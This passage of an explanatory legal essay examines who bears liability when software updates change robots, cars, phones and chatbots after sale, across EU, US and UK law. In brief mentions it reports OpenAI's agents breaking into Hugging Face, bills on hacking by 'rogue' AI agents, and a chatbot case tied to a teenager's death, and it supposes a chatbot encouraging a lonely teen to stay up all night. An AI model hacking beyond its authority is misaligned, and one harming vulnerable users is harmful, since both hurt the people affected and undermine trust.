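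National governments may not be able to close this gap. Article 4 of the sales directive forbids national rules that diverge from the directive, though a government could argue that this ban doesn't apply because the directive has no rule on such changes.

### American warranties and the FTC

In the United States, a seller's description of a product can create an express warranty. A sale by a merchant also normally carries an implied warranty that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose. But sales law generally judges both at delivery, so they may not cover a robot that could load every basket when it was delivered in January but later lost that ability. In many states the seller can also exclude the implied warranty by selling the product "as is".

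The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 restricts such exclusions. A company that gives a written warranty, which the Act doesn't require, can't disclaim the implied warranties altogether, though it may be able to limit how long they last. Consumers who win can also recover their lawyers' fees, without which few people would sue over a small loss. Even so, a typical written warranty against defects in materials and workmanship may not cover an update that works as the maker intended.

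The FTC can act against unfair practices after the sale. In 2016 its staff examined a decision by Nest, which Google's parent owned, to switch off the service that Revolv smart home hubs needed to work. They closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds. The inquiry suggests that the FTC may regard such a shutdown as unfair, but it set no precedent.

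American buyers therefore depend heavily on what companies tell them before they buy. Few of the product pages in the FTC staff's 2024 survey gave a support period. According to heise's *Networked devices mostly violate US consumer protection*, some of those that did promised support "as long as your device is fully functional", which guarantees little if the device needs updates to keep working. FTC staff also searched the web and found no support information for 124 of the 184 products. They warned that failing to disclose the support period may violate the Magnuson-Moss Act if the product comes with a written warranty. It may also be deceptive if the maker has given buyers an impression of how long the product will be usable.

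European online shops rarely say how long a device will receive updates unless a regulator makes them. Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán (2026) examined 34,187 product pages in European online stores for *Missing, Present and Conflicting*. Amazon's sites gave an update period for fewer than 1 percent of devices, and the Chinese shopping site Temu gave none. Two Dutch shops gave one for between 15 and 92 percent, depending on the type of device. The Dutch consumer authority has required large online shops to provide this information since 2020, so enforcement seems to work.

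The information may still be wrong. Shops often gave a shorter support period than the manufacturer did, so someone who relied on the shop's figure might throw away a television with years of support left.

### Phones that became slower

In early 2017 Apple released an update that slowed some iPhones. Their ageing batteries couldn't always supply enough power, so the phones were shutting down without warning. Slowing the processor prevented many of the shutdowns, but Apple didn't explain this clearly until December. By then some owners had probably bought a new phone when a new battery would have been enough.

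Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million in October 2018. It found that Apple had pressed iPhone 6 owners to install an operating system designed for a newer model without warning them that their phones might shut down. Apple had then released a fix without warning them that it slowed the phones. Half of the fine was for giving owners too little information about how batteries age. The authority also fined Samsung €5 million for pressing owners of an older phone to install an update that caused serious faults.

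In France, Apple agreed in February 2020 to pay €25 million after the consumer authority concluded that it had misled owners by omission. A month later it agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle claims in the United States, while denying wrongdoing. Owners who filed claims received about $92 per phone in early 2024, seven years after the update.

The Italian and French cases concerned what Apple had failed to tell people. Neither authority established a rule against slowing down phones after sale, so a company that sent the same update with a clear warning would have had a good defence. Allowing that defence is reasonable for this update, since a slow phone is better than one that switches off during an emergency call. It would be much less reasonable for a company that openly slowed down old phones to sell new ones.

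Lawyers for the American owners also argued that the update amounted to trespass and computer intrusion. If courts accepted that argument, makers might need informed consent for any update that takes something away, but the case settled before any court finally decided the point.

### Tesla's battery update

In May 2019, after several of its cars caught fire, Tesla changed how its batteries charged and described the update as a precaution. Some owners of older Model S cars found they could no longer charge the battery fully and had lost part of their range. One of them, David Rasmussen, sued in August.

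The case covered 1,743 cars. Their maximum battery voltage was about 10 percent lower for three months and 7 percent lower for another seven months, until Tesla sent a corrective update in March 2020. By the 2021 settlement, 1,552 of the cars had their full voltage back, and Tesla had replaced the batteries in 57 others. Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million, which gave each owner $625.

The settlement was fair compensation for ten months of shorter journeys, though perhaps not for owners who sold their cars during that time. But it didn't establish whether the restriction on charging was necessary. If full charging created an unreasonable risk of fire, Tesla should have declared a defect and recalled the cars. Otherwise, safety was a poor reason for taking away range that owners had paid for. Owners couldn't tell which was true because only Tesla had the data.

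### A companion app that changed

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic role play from its AI companion app, Replika. Some users had paid for the feature, and many complained that their companion was no longer the same. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied the reaction in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Users who felt that their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn the companion and to value the new version less than the original. People who post about an update may be unusually upset, but controlled experiments gave the same result.

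Luka brought back the old version in March for people who had joined before February. Under Article 19, a European subscriber might have been entitled to notice and a partial refund. A refund is a poor remedy for someone who misses a companion. Users wanted the old version, which a company can offer under Article 19 to stop them from cancelling but doesn't have to.

OpenAI faced similar protests in August 2025, when it replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with GPT-5. It brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, but withdrew it again in February 2026.

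A company may have good reasons for such a change. Around the time Luka removed the role play, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. An absolute right to the old version would have kept those risks in place.

### Minimum support and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, passed in 2024, gives buyers more certainty about security updates. According to Vetrivel and colleagues, its main rule is that makers must provide these updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Makers must also disclose the month and year when support ends.

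These duties apply fully from 11 December 2027, so the Act will generally not require five years of updates for a robot supplied in January 2027. It excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. It also does not protect functions unrelated to security, so a maker could fill a fridge's screen with adverts and still comply by providing security updates for five years.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices, the EU law behind the Italian and French cases against Apple, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect much of the EU. The European Parliament and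 the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

The proposal seems unlikely to help the robot's owner much. The summary in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* lists manipulative design, addictive features, influencers and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, but not the removal of functions from products people already own. The 14 main recommendations in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, don't cover it either.

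The digital rights group EFF argues in *Digital Fairness in the EU* that remote control after purchase turns ownership into "a conditional rental". The Stop Killing Games campaign wants to stop publishers from making games unusable after sale. It gathered more than a million signatures but failed to get a law of its own, and it now hopes to amend the Digital Fairness Act, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). In the United States, Representative Ritchie Torres plans a bill to protect people who buy games, including online games that publishers later shut down, as Wilde (2026) reports in *US lawmaker calls videogame purchases rentals disguised as sales*.

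The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) opposed the Act before the Commission published it, arguing that existing consumer law is flexible enough and that a new law would duplicate it. Apple's fines support that argument for cases where a company hides what an update does, but they don't show that existing law helps an owner who is told honestly that her robot will lose a function tomorrow.

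### Refusing or reversing an update

An owner may want to keep her product as it is, and Recital 30 of the sales directive states that consumers should remain free to choose whether to install updates. But if she doesn't install a necessary update within a reasonable time, the seller isn't liable for faults that result solely from its absence. This exemption applies only if the seller told her about the update and the consequences of not installing it, and if bad installation instructions didn't cause her failure to install it.

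The freedom to refuse an update does little for buyers if the product installs updates automatically, or if the maker penalises them for refusing. In 2010 Sony released an update for the PlayStation 3 that removed a feature the console had come with, the option of installing another operating system. Owners who declined the update lost access to Sony's online network, which had also come with the console, and couldn't play some newer games.

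The Cyber Resilience Act will make it easier to refuse some updates. Where a product installs security updates automatically, users must be able to postpone them or opt out. Makers must also deliver security updates separately from changes to functions where this is technically feasible. The Act doesn't give the owner of a household robot an explicit right to refuse an update that makes its arm move faster, but it should allow her to get security updates without that change.

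Neither of the two EU contract directives gives buyers a general right to return to an earlier version. The neighbour can ask the seller to repair her robot. The seller could do this by reinstalling the January software, but can also restore the missing function another way.

Makers object that old versions are unsafe to maintain. Once a maker releases a security update, criminals can study it to find the weakness it fixes, then attack products that still have the old software. They can also use those products to attack other people, so an owner who refuses the update puts others at risk too.

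Letting owners refuse updates also quickly adds to the maker's work. Suppose a maker sends four updates a year for five years. If owners can stop at any version, the maker may have to support 21 versions, including the original, and adapt every security fix to each one. If it instead lets owners turn ten functions on or off separately, there are 1,024 possible combinations, which would make a fault like Waymo's school bus problem much harder to find.

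EU legislators partly accepted this argument. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a software maker that has released a substantially modified version may limit its security fixes to the latest version, provided users can upgrade to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their equipment.

The objection is convincing against a right to keep every old version indefinitely, but much less so against a right to refuse changes unrelated to safety or security. Samsung could let people keep their fridges free of adverts without maintaining an old version of the whole system. If a maker can't preserve a function safely, as Tesla suggested about charging its older batteries, it should remove the function and pay the owner for the loss. EU sales law can already produce roughly that result through a price reduction. But the claim is much weaker once the seller's ordinary two-year liability has ended,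 and many people keep a car or a fridge far longer.

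## Relying on fault, warnings and contract

EU sales law and the new EU liability directive both make a business liable for a bad update even if its engineers did everything properly. Many software companies think this is too strict. They believe a maker should pay when its carelessness hurts someone, and that otherwise its warnings and the contract the buyer accepted should determine who bears the loss.

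### Why fault might be enough

In a negligence case, a court asks whether someone took reasonable care, regardless of the day of sale. It can ask this about an update sent in February as easily as about a design finished two years earlier. If the engineers who sped up the kitchen robot's arm never tried it near a full kettle, the neighbour with the scalded foot has a claim, and nobody has to decide when the defect arose. A careless update sent in 2038 to a robot from 2027 can also support a claim, although the EU directive's ten-year limit would already have expired. Some American states have their own time limits.

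In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand described reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A business is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose testing a robot in cluttered kitchens costs $200,000 and would prevent about five scalds, each costing the victim $20,000. The test would prevent about $100,000 of harm, so a maker that skips it isn't negligent. If the maker had sold ten times as many robots, the same test would prevent about 50 scalds and $1 million of harm, and skipping it would be negligent.

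Strict liability would make the maker pay for the five scalds in the first case, but the maker still wouldn't run the test, because compensating five people is cheaper. Supporters of fault-based liability can therefore argue that strict liability sometimes transfers money without making anything safer. That is true, but under a fault rule the neighbour, who wasn't careless either, would have to bear the loss of three weeks' wages.

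Another argument is that software differs too much from manufactured goods. The classic case for strict liability is the exploding fizzy drink bottle. Even a careful factory turns out a few bad bottles, and the person holding one can rarely show what went wrong in production. Software doesn't have this problem, because every copy of a version is the same. Its faults lie in design and warnings, for which the Restatement (Third) already uses a test close to negligence. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. On-site learning weakens this argument, because the two neighbours' robots were identical when they left the factory and only one became dangerous.

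The dispute is decades old, and the US National Cybersecurity Strategy of 2023 revived it, according to the Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024).

### Contracts between unequal parties

The parties to a contract can choose terms that suit them. A hospital that buys scheduling software can bargain for two weeks' notice of each update, time to test it and the right to go back to the old version. A florist that uses the same software may prefer to pay less and accept updates as they are released.

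A household can't bargain like this. It taps "accept" when the robot first starts, and the terms often let the maker change both the software and the terms themselves. Many American contracts also require private arbitration of disputes and forbid group lawsuits. American tort law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract, so the owner of the old cutlery basket depends on the terms she accepted. She has more protection if she is physically injured, because the Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a term limiting compensation for injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable.

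Even businesses can lack bargaining power. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. Contracts also don't protect visitors who never signed them.

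### Duties after the sale

American tort law gives makers some duties towards people who already own their products. Under section 10 of the Restatement (Third), a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. That is so when four conditions hold:

- The seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
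- The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
- A warning can reach these people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The second and third conditions used to protect most makers of household goods because a kettle company, for example, does not know who owns its kettles twelve years after selling them. The robot's maker can put a message on every robot's screen immediately, so it will struggle to argue that a warning was impractical. But not every state has accepted the duty to warn, and owners who get weekly warnings may stop reading them.

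The duty to recall in section 11 is much narrower. It arises only if a government order made under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily. The seller is then liable if it carries out the recall unreasonably. Otherwise, a company that discovers a danger can warn the owners and leave the product as it is, though it remains liable for any defect that existed at the time of sale.

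The 1998 Restatement justifies this narrow duty by the cost of retrieving products. It also points out that makers would face enormous bills if they had to recall older models after every safety improvement. The first reason has little force when the maker can repair a product by sending a file overnight, but the second still has some.

Section 11 may also treat an over-the-air fix as the start of a voluntary recall, so customers can sue if the maker carries it out badly. Oddly, a maker that sends no fix has no duty to recall.

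### The rule on later repairs

Suppose the robot's maker hears about the scald in April and sends an update in May that stops the arm from pushing hot containers. In an American federal court, the neighbour's lawyer generally can't use the update as evidence that something had been wrong with the robot. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 407* reproduces in an older wording, covers measures taken after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. A party can't use them to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

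The rule is meant to stop companies from putting off repairs for fear of what a jury will think. It originally mentioned only negligence and other culpable conduct, and federal courts disagreed about whether it covered strict liability. A 1997 amendment extended it to product defects, as McQuillan (2023) recounts in *Limiting Limited Liability*.

The rule covers changes to designs and warnings as well as repairs. However, a company's own review of an accident generally falls outside it, according to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, so the jury may be allowed to see a memo explaining why the robot pushed the kettle even if it can't hear about the repair. A lawyer can also use the repair for other purposes. For example, if the maker tells the jury that no software could have recognised a hot kettle, the lawyer can introduce the May update to show that it was feasible.

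States have their own versions of the rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester*, the California Supreme Court held that the state's rule did not extend to strict liability, because a large company worried about its image and future lawsuits would make the repair anyway. Many states have accepted that reasoning, according to *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*. Under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a maker's written notice to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove the defect. By contrast, the plaintiff in a Florida lawsuit over a fatal crash could not use Tesla's Autopilot recall as an admission, the Daily Journal explained.

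### When repairs arrive every fortnight

Rule 407 was written for a company that repairs something because of an accident. If a maker sends an update every fortnight and a case reaches trial three years after the injury, 78 updates will have followed the injury. Most will have had nothing to do with it, but several may have made such an injury less likely.

Federal courts disagree about when to exclude evidence of safety measures taken after an injury, as two cases in McQuillan's article show. Denise Chlopek wore a cooling device continuously after foot surgery and lost most of a toe. The manufacturer later changed the label to warn against using the device for more than 12 hours a day. In 2007 a federal appeals court kept the new label from the jury and held that the company's motive was irrelevant, since the change made injuries less likely. In a 2021 case about hernia mesh, however, a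 federal court in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure, because otherwise the rule could exclude something a company did ten years afterwards.

Under the approach in Chlopek's case, nearly every safety update after the accident stays out of evidence, even one that engineers had begun months before. But according to *§407 Subsequent Remedial Measures*, Missouri's courts don't exclude measures that the company had planned before the accident, because the rule is meant for those whom the accident alerted to the danger. A regular date for updates shouldn't count as such a plan, since the company may have decided what to put in the May update only after the scald. The court would have to find out when engineers started work on that particular change. A company may also repair a fault before it hears that anybody was hurt, a problem Boyko and Vacca discuss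 in *Who Knew?* (2007).

The Ohio court's approach suits frequent updates better. It protects the repair that the scald prompted, and the judge can still exclude unrelated updates as irrelevant or misleading. Companies change software for many reasons, and a jury shown a list of 78 updates might assume that each one fixed a fault.

A company that updates its robots every fortnight seems unlikely to stop because of a rule of evidence, so the reasoning in *Ault* may fit software better than it fitted vehicles. But this is a guess, and *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a teaching text on evidence, points out that neither side has data on whether the rule changes what mass producers do.

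Rule 407 doesn't stop the neighbour's lawyer from showing the jury the February update, which caused the scald, because that update came before the injury. The rule restricts only what the jury hears, so it doesn't by itself stop the lawyer from demanding the later updates while preparing the case.

### Chatbots and driving software in American courts

If software isn't a product, injured people generally have to prove carelessness. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with one of the chatbots that play characters in Character Technologies' app. When his mother sued, the company argued that strict liability didn't apply because the app was software rather than a tangible good. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

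The court treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design, such as a lack of safeguards, rather than ideas or expression in the conversations. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, connect this with the lawsuits over social media addiction, in which plaintiffs attacked endless scrolling and notifications instead of what other users had posted. They conclude that courts now ask whether a particular feature works like the parts and safety mechanisms that product liability already covers, rather than whether software in general is a product.

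The distinction between design and words should be easy to apply to a robot's arm, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot. If a company replaces the chatbot's model and the new one encourages a lonely teenager to stay up all night, the fault might lie in the design, the words or both.

The ruling only allowed the mother to proceed with her claims. Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard them. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope or let their lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* argues more calmly that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI without new doctrines. That supports people who want no new legislation, but it doesn't support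 relying on fault alone, because the existing law that proved flexible included strict liability.

Another Florida case did reach a jury. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S with Autopilot hit a parked car in Key Largo, and the parked car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida let strict liability claims for defective design and failure to warn go to trial, but not the claim for defective manufacture. It also accepted that a design could be defective even if the driver had been negligent. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one third responsible, and the award against the company was about $243 million.

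Other courts may disagree. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University notes that one state classified an online gambling app as a product while another did not. She adds that the usual tests assess a static condition, whereas products with AI exhibit behaviour. Negligence law sets standards of behaviour for people and companies, but not for products. Duffourc proposes a new category of "risk management defects" for products with AI. The name suggests that courts would examine how the maker handled the risk, which would bring strict liability close to negligence again.

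OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a product and that AI chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It has also argued that it had no duty to warn because it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Meanwhile, eight state attorneys general filed suits against the company on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

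### Bills in Congress

A federal statute could settle whether AI is a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. The bill would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Neither chamber appears to have passed it, and it will lapse unless both do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

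Senate negotiators have since discussed a law closer to the fault view. It would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The draft also contains a duty of care and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a standard of fault. The law's effect would depend largely on whether the override also reached ordinary state tort law, the basis of the claims against Character Technologies.

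Hawley has also joined the Democrat Chris Murphy in proposing criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The bill covers both developers and operators, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Hawley wants new AI rules, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports. Warnings and contracts protect third parties least. In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

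### The directive Europe withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help injured people sue for carelessness under national law. The directive would have kept fault as the basis for liability, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make companies more competitive.

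*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 about reviving such rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called their withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that its manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, and that parts of it don't yet apply.

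Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient. The split doesn't follow party lines exactly. Jahangir's interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) lists Axel Voss, a centre-right German, among the members who see gaps in the law.

Kokalari's answer misses part of the problem, because the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but those fines don't compensate the people harmed. The charger comparison is also weak, because the new product liability directive already treats software that injures someone much like a faulty charger. The remaining gap is losses that directive leaves out, such as discrimination, and harm from systems that nobody has put on the market. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A business harmed in such a break-in would probably have to prove fault under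 national law, which the withdrawn directive might have made easier.

### The British review

Britain is considering moving away from this view. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published provisional proposals on 8 October 2026 and is taking responses until 14 January 2027. The present law, from 1987, imposes strict liability but concentrates on damage from tangible products.

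According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the reformed law would cover software, AI systems and the design features of social media platforms. If a producer substantially modified a product, the time limit for claims would restart. Producers would keep their existing defences, with changes for digital products. Where proof was exceptionally difficult, courts could presume a defect unless the producer disproved it, and there would be a mechanism for sharing the risk. The government has separately promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*.

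### Proving carelessness from outside

The Law Commission found signs in the reported cases that claimants struggle to prove a defect and its effects, especially in complex technical cases, even though those claimants don't have to prove fault. Under negligence law, the neighbour with the scalded foot would also need to show what the maker tested before it sent the February update, what the results were and why it released the update anyway. The main objection to relying on fault is that only the maker has this information.

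Defenders of negligence can answer that American courts let claimants get evidence from inside a company, because before a trial each side has to hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses. Ulmer and colleagues warn companies to expect extensive demands for information about design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even in cases they eventually win. Some companies settle because they fear an unpredictable jury.

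Courts can sometimes infer carelessness without such documents, if the accident wouldn't normally happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. An over-the-air update fits the second condition well. The first is hard to meet, partly because software companies have long argued that even careful programmers can't avoid every error. That argument makes it hard for a court to treat an error as proof that someone was careless.

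The reply works best for deaths and very serious injuries. A family with a claim worth millions can find a lawyer who will work for a share of the award and pay experts to read thousands of test records. A claim for three weeks' lost wages wouldn't cover the first expert's bill. If the owner's contract requires arbitration, she may also get far fewer documents and be unable to join a group claim. Courts in most of continental Europe have traditionally ordered much less disclosure than American courts, so people there have had even less chance of seeing a maker's test results. The new product liability directive makes proof easier for people who sue under it, but not for those who have to rely on negligence.

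## When a change makes a new product, and whose product it is

A court hearing a negligence claim doesn't have to decide whether an updated robot is still the robot the family bought. Under American recall law, NHTSA can likewise act against a dangerous car whether or not the last update made it a new product.

A regulator that approves changes in advance has to decide when a change makes a new product, because it must say which changes are big enough to need approval. Under the EU's liability directive, a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period for claims and can make someone other than the original manufacturer count as the manufacturer. In sales law, treating an updated robot as a new product could even hurt a buyer like the neighbour with the old cutlery basket, who wants the robot she paid for and hasn't bought another.

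### Three tests and one flight of stairs

Suppose the maker sold the kitchen robot for use on a single floor, and an update in March 2029 lets it climb stairs to fetch the washing. The robot weighs 40 kilograms and could now fall down a staircase onto someone.

Under Article 4(18) of the European Union's liability directive, a modification is substantial if it counts as substantial under the relevant product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. The stair-climbing update changes what the robot does and creates a new hazard, so it is substantial unless the maker foresaw the change.

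Recital 39 describes a wider test, under which a change to either the product's intended functions or its risk profile would alone be enough. A court should follow the article, but a claimant could cite the recital when an update gives the robot a new function without clearly making it more dangerous.

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) has a similar test in Article 13. A change is substantial only if it affects safety in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new, different or greater hazard. Changes that consumers make, or have made for them, for their own use don't count. The stairs update came from the maker, so it is substantial here too. But a substantial change adds duties only for a company that modifies another company's product, which then takes on the manufacturer's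 safety duties that the original maker already has.

The AI Act's test for a substantial change applies only to high-risk systems. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that an unforeseen change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The change doesn't have to increase risk, so even an unforeseen update that made a system much more accurate could need a new assessment, though the provider wouldn't have to repeat tests on aspects the update didn't change.

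| | Liability directive's own test | General Product Safety Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the change must affect | Original performance, purpose or type | Safety | Compliance or intended purpose |
| New, different or greater hazard needed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where the maker must have foreseen the change to escape the test | Initial risk assessment | Initial risk assessment | Initial conformity assessment |
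| Unforeseen stairs update | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial, if the robot is high-risk |
| Main consequence | New ten-year period | Outsider gets a manufacturer's duties | New conformity assessment |

It is less certain which of these tests would govern a real household robot. Article 13 of the safety regulation doesn't apply to products for which harmonised EU legislation sets specific requirements, and a connected robot probably has to meet some. If it counts as machinery, which is doubtful for a household appliance, the Machinery Regulation supplies the test. Most of that regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Under its test, as summarised in Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the new risk must also be serious enough to require additional guards or safety devices, or further measures to keep the machine stable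 or strong. The risk of a robot toppling on the stairs would probably meet that condition.

The AI Act probably won't apply directly to a robot that counts as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery out of most of the Act's direct rules in July 2026, and the Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. For a robot under other product rules, much would depend on whether the climbing software is a "safety component". The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks, and still covers those whose failure endangers people. A recital excludes software that serves only convenience or automation, which fairly describes fetching the washing, but climbing software fits the second part of the definition rather well.

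The same regulation fixed the start of the high-risk rules at the latest dates in the Commission's 2025 proposal. A model already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company with an old recruitment tool therefore has to consider whether an improvement is worth a full assessment.

### What the maker foresaw

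Suppose two makers send out the same stairs update in March 2029. One had considered stairs before it sold its first robot in January 2027. Its engineers had pushed prototypes down staircases, limited the load and made the robot wait while anyone was on the steps. The other had never considered stairs, so only its update is a substantial modification and only its robots get a new ten-year period. If a robot of each make injures a visitor in June 2038, the careless maker may have to pay under the directive, while the ten-year period for the careful maker's robot has ended. That may be a fair reward for preparation, but it leaves the visitor injured by that robot with no claim under the directive.

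During the first ten years, the forecast makes little difference to a maker's own liability, because the maker is liable anyway for defective software within its control.

A very broad forecast, for example that future updates may give the robot new ways of moving, probably wouldn't be enough. The directive requires the maker to have foreseen "that change" in a risk assessment, and a general statement about movement doesn't assess the risk of a 40-kilogram robot falling downstairs. The AI Act's exemption for planned learning is more explicit, because Recital 128 requires the provider to have assessed the changes as well as listed them.

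A maker whose forecast is both broad and detailed would avoid the test. Schnurr describes this as a strategic choice for providers of high-risk systems, who can assess a wide range of changes at the start or risk repeating the assessment later. There is little wrong with that if the maker really does the safety work. The forecast also weakens the maker's legal defence, because a company that wrote in 2027 that its robot might fall on someone can hardly tell a court in 2030 that nobody could have discovered the danger.

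The more serious weakness is that, for most consumer products, nobody outside the company checks the forecast when it is written. The safety regulation requires the maker to carry out an internal risk analysis and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. A small firm that wants to sell stair-climbing software for another company's robot has no right to read that analysis, even though its contents help determine whether the firm's change is substantial.

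A maker can also forecast correctly how a change will affect its own product and miss the effect on another. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation will be, and a separate system on the ward uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system was tuned to the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, and the ward system has not been changed at all.

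### Many small changes

The legal tests examine one modification at a time, so a maker could transform a product through updates that are each too small to count. Drug trials have a similar problem. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is compared only with the last one that passed, the standard can fall a little with every trial. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this gradual decline, called bio-creep, in medical software that its maker keeps updating.

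Suppose an intensive care monitor detects 90 percent of emergencies, and each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the version before it. A first update that lowers detection to 89 percent passes, and so does a second that lowers it to 88 percent. After ten such updates the monitor detects 80 percent, although no single update broke the rule. If the maker has to compare each update with the original instead, the second update fails because it is two points below 90. Apart from errors in measurement, the monitor then can't fall below 89 percent, however many updates follow.

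Requiring every update to improve something doesn't stop a product from getting worse. Feng and colleagues simulated a maker whose updates had to improve either sensitivity (the share of diseased cases the software catches) or specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly leaves alone), and could lower the other by no more than five points. Each update gained 1.25 points on one measure and lost 2.5 on the other, and the next update did the reverse, so every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

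They compared six approval policies. Two check each update against every version approved so far. One of these caps the expected number of bad approvals within a set period, and the other allows more approvals for a maker that keeps proving improvements. The table gives the software's average sensitivity at the end of two simulations. In the second, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

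| Approval policy | Steady decline | Gains, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, capped errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, more room after improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

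In the steady decline, the software lost about seven points when updates were compared with the latest version, and less than one when they were compared with the original. But the original is a poor standard once the software has improved. In the second simulation, later versions could lose much of what earlier updates had gained and still look acceptable compared with the original. Checking against all approved versions worked in both cases.

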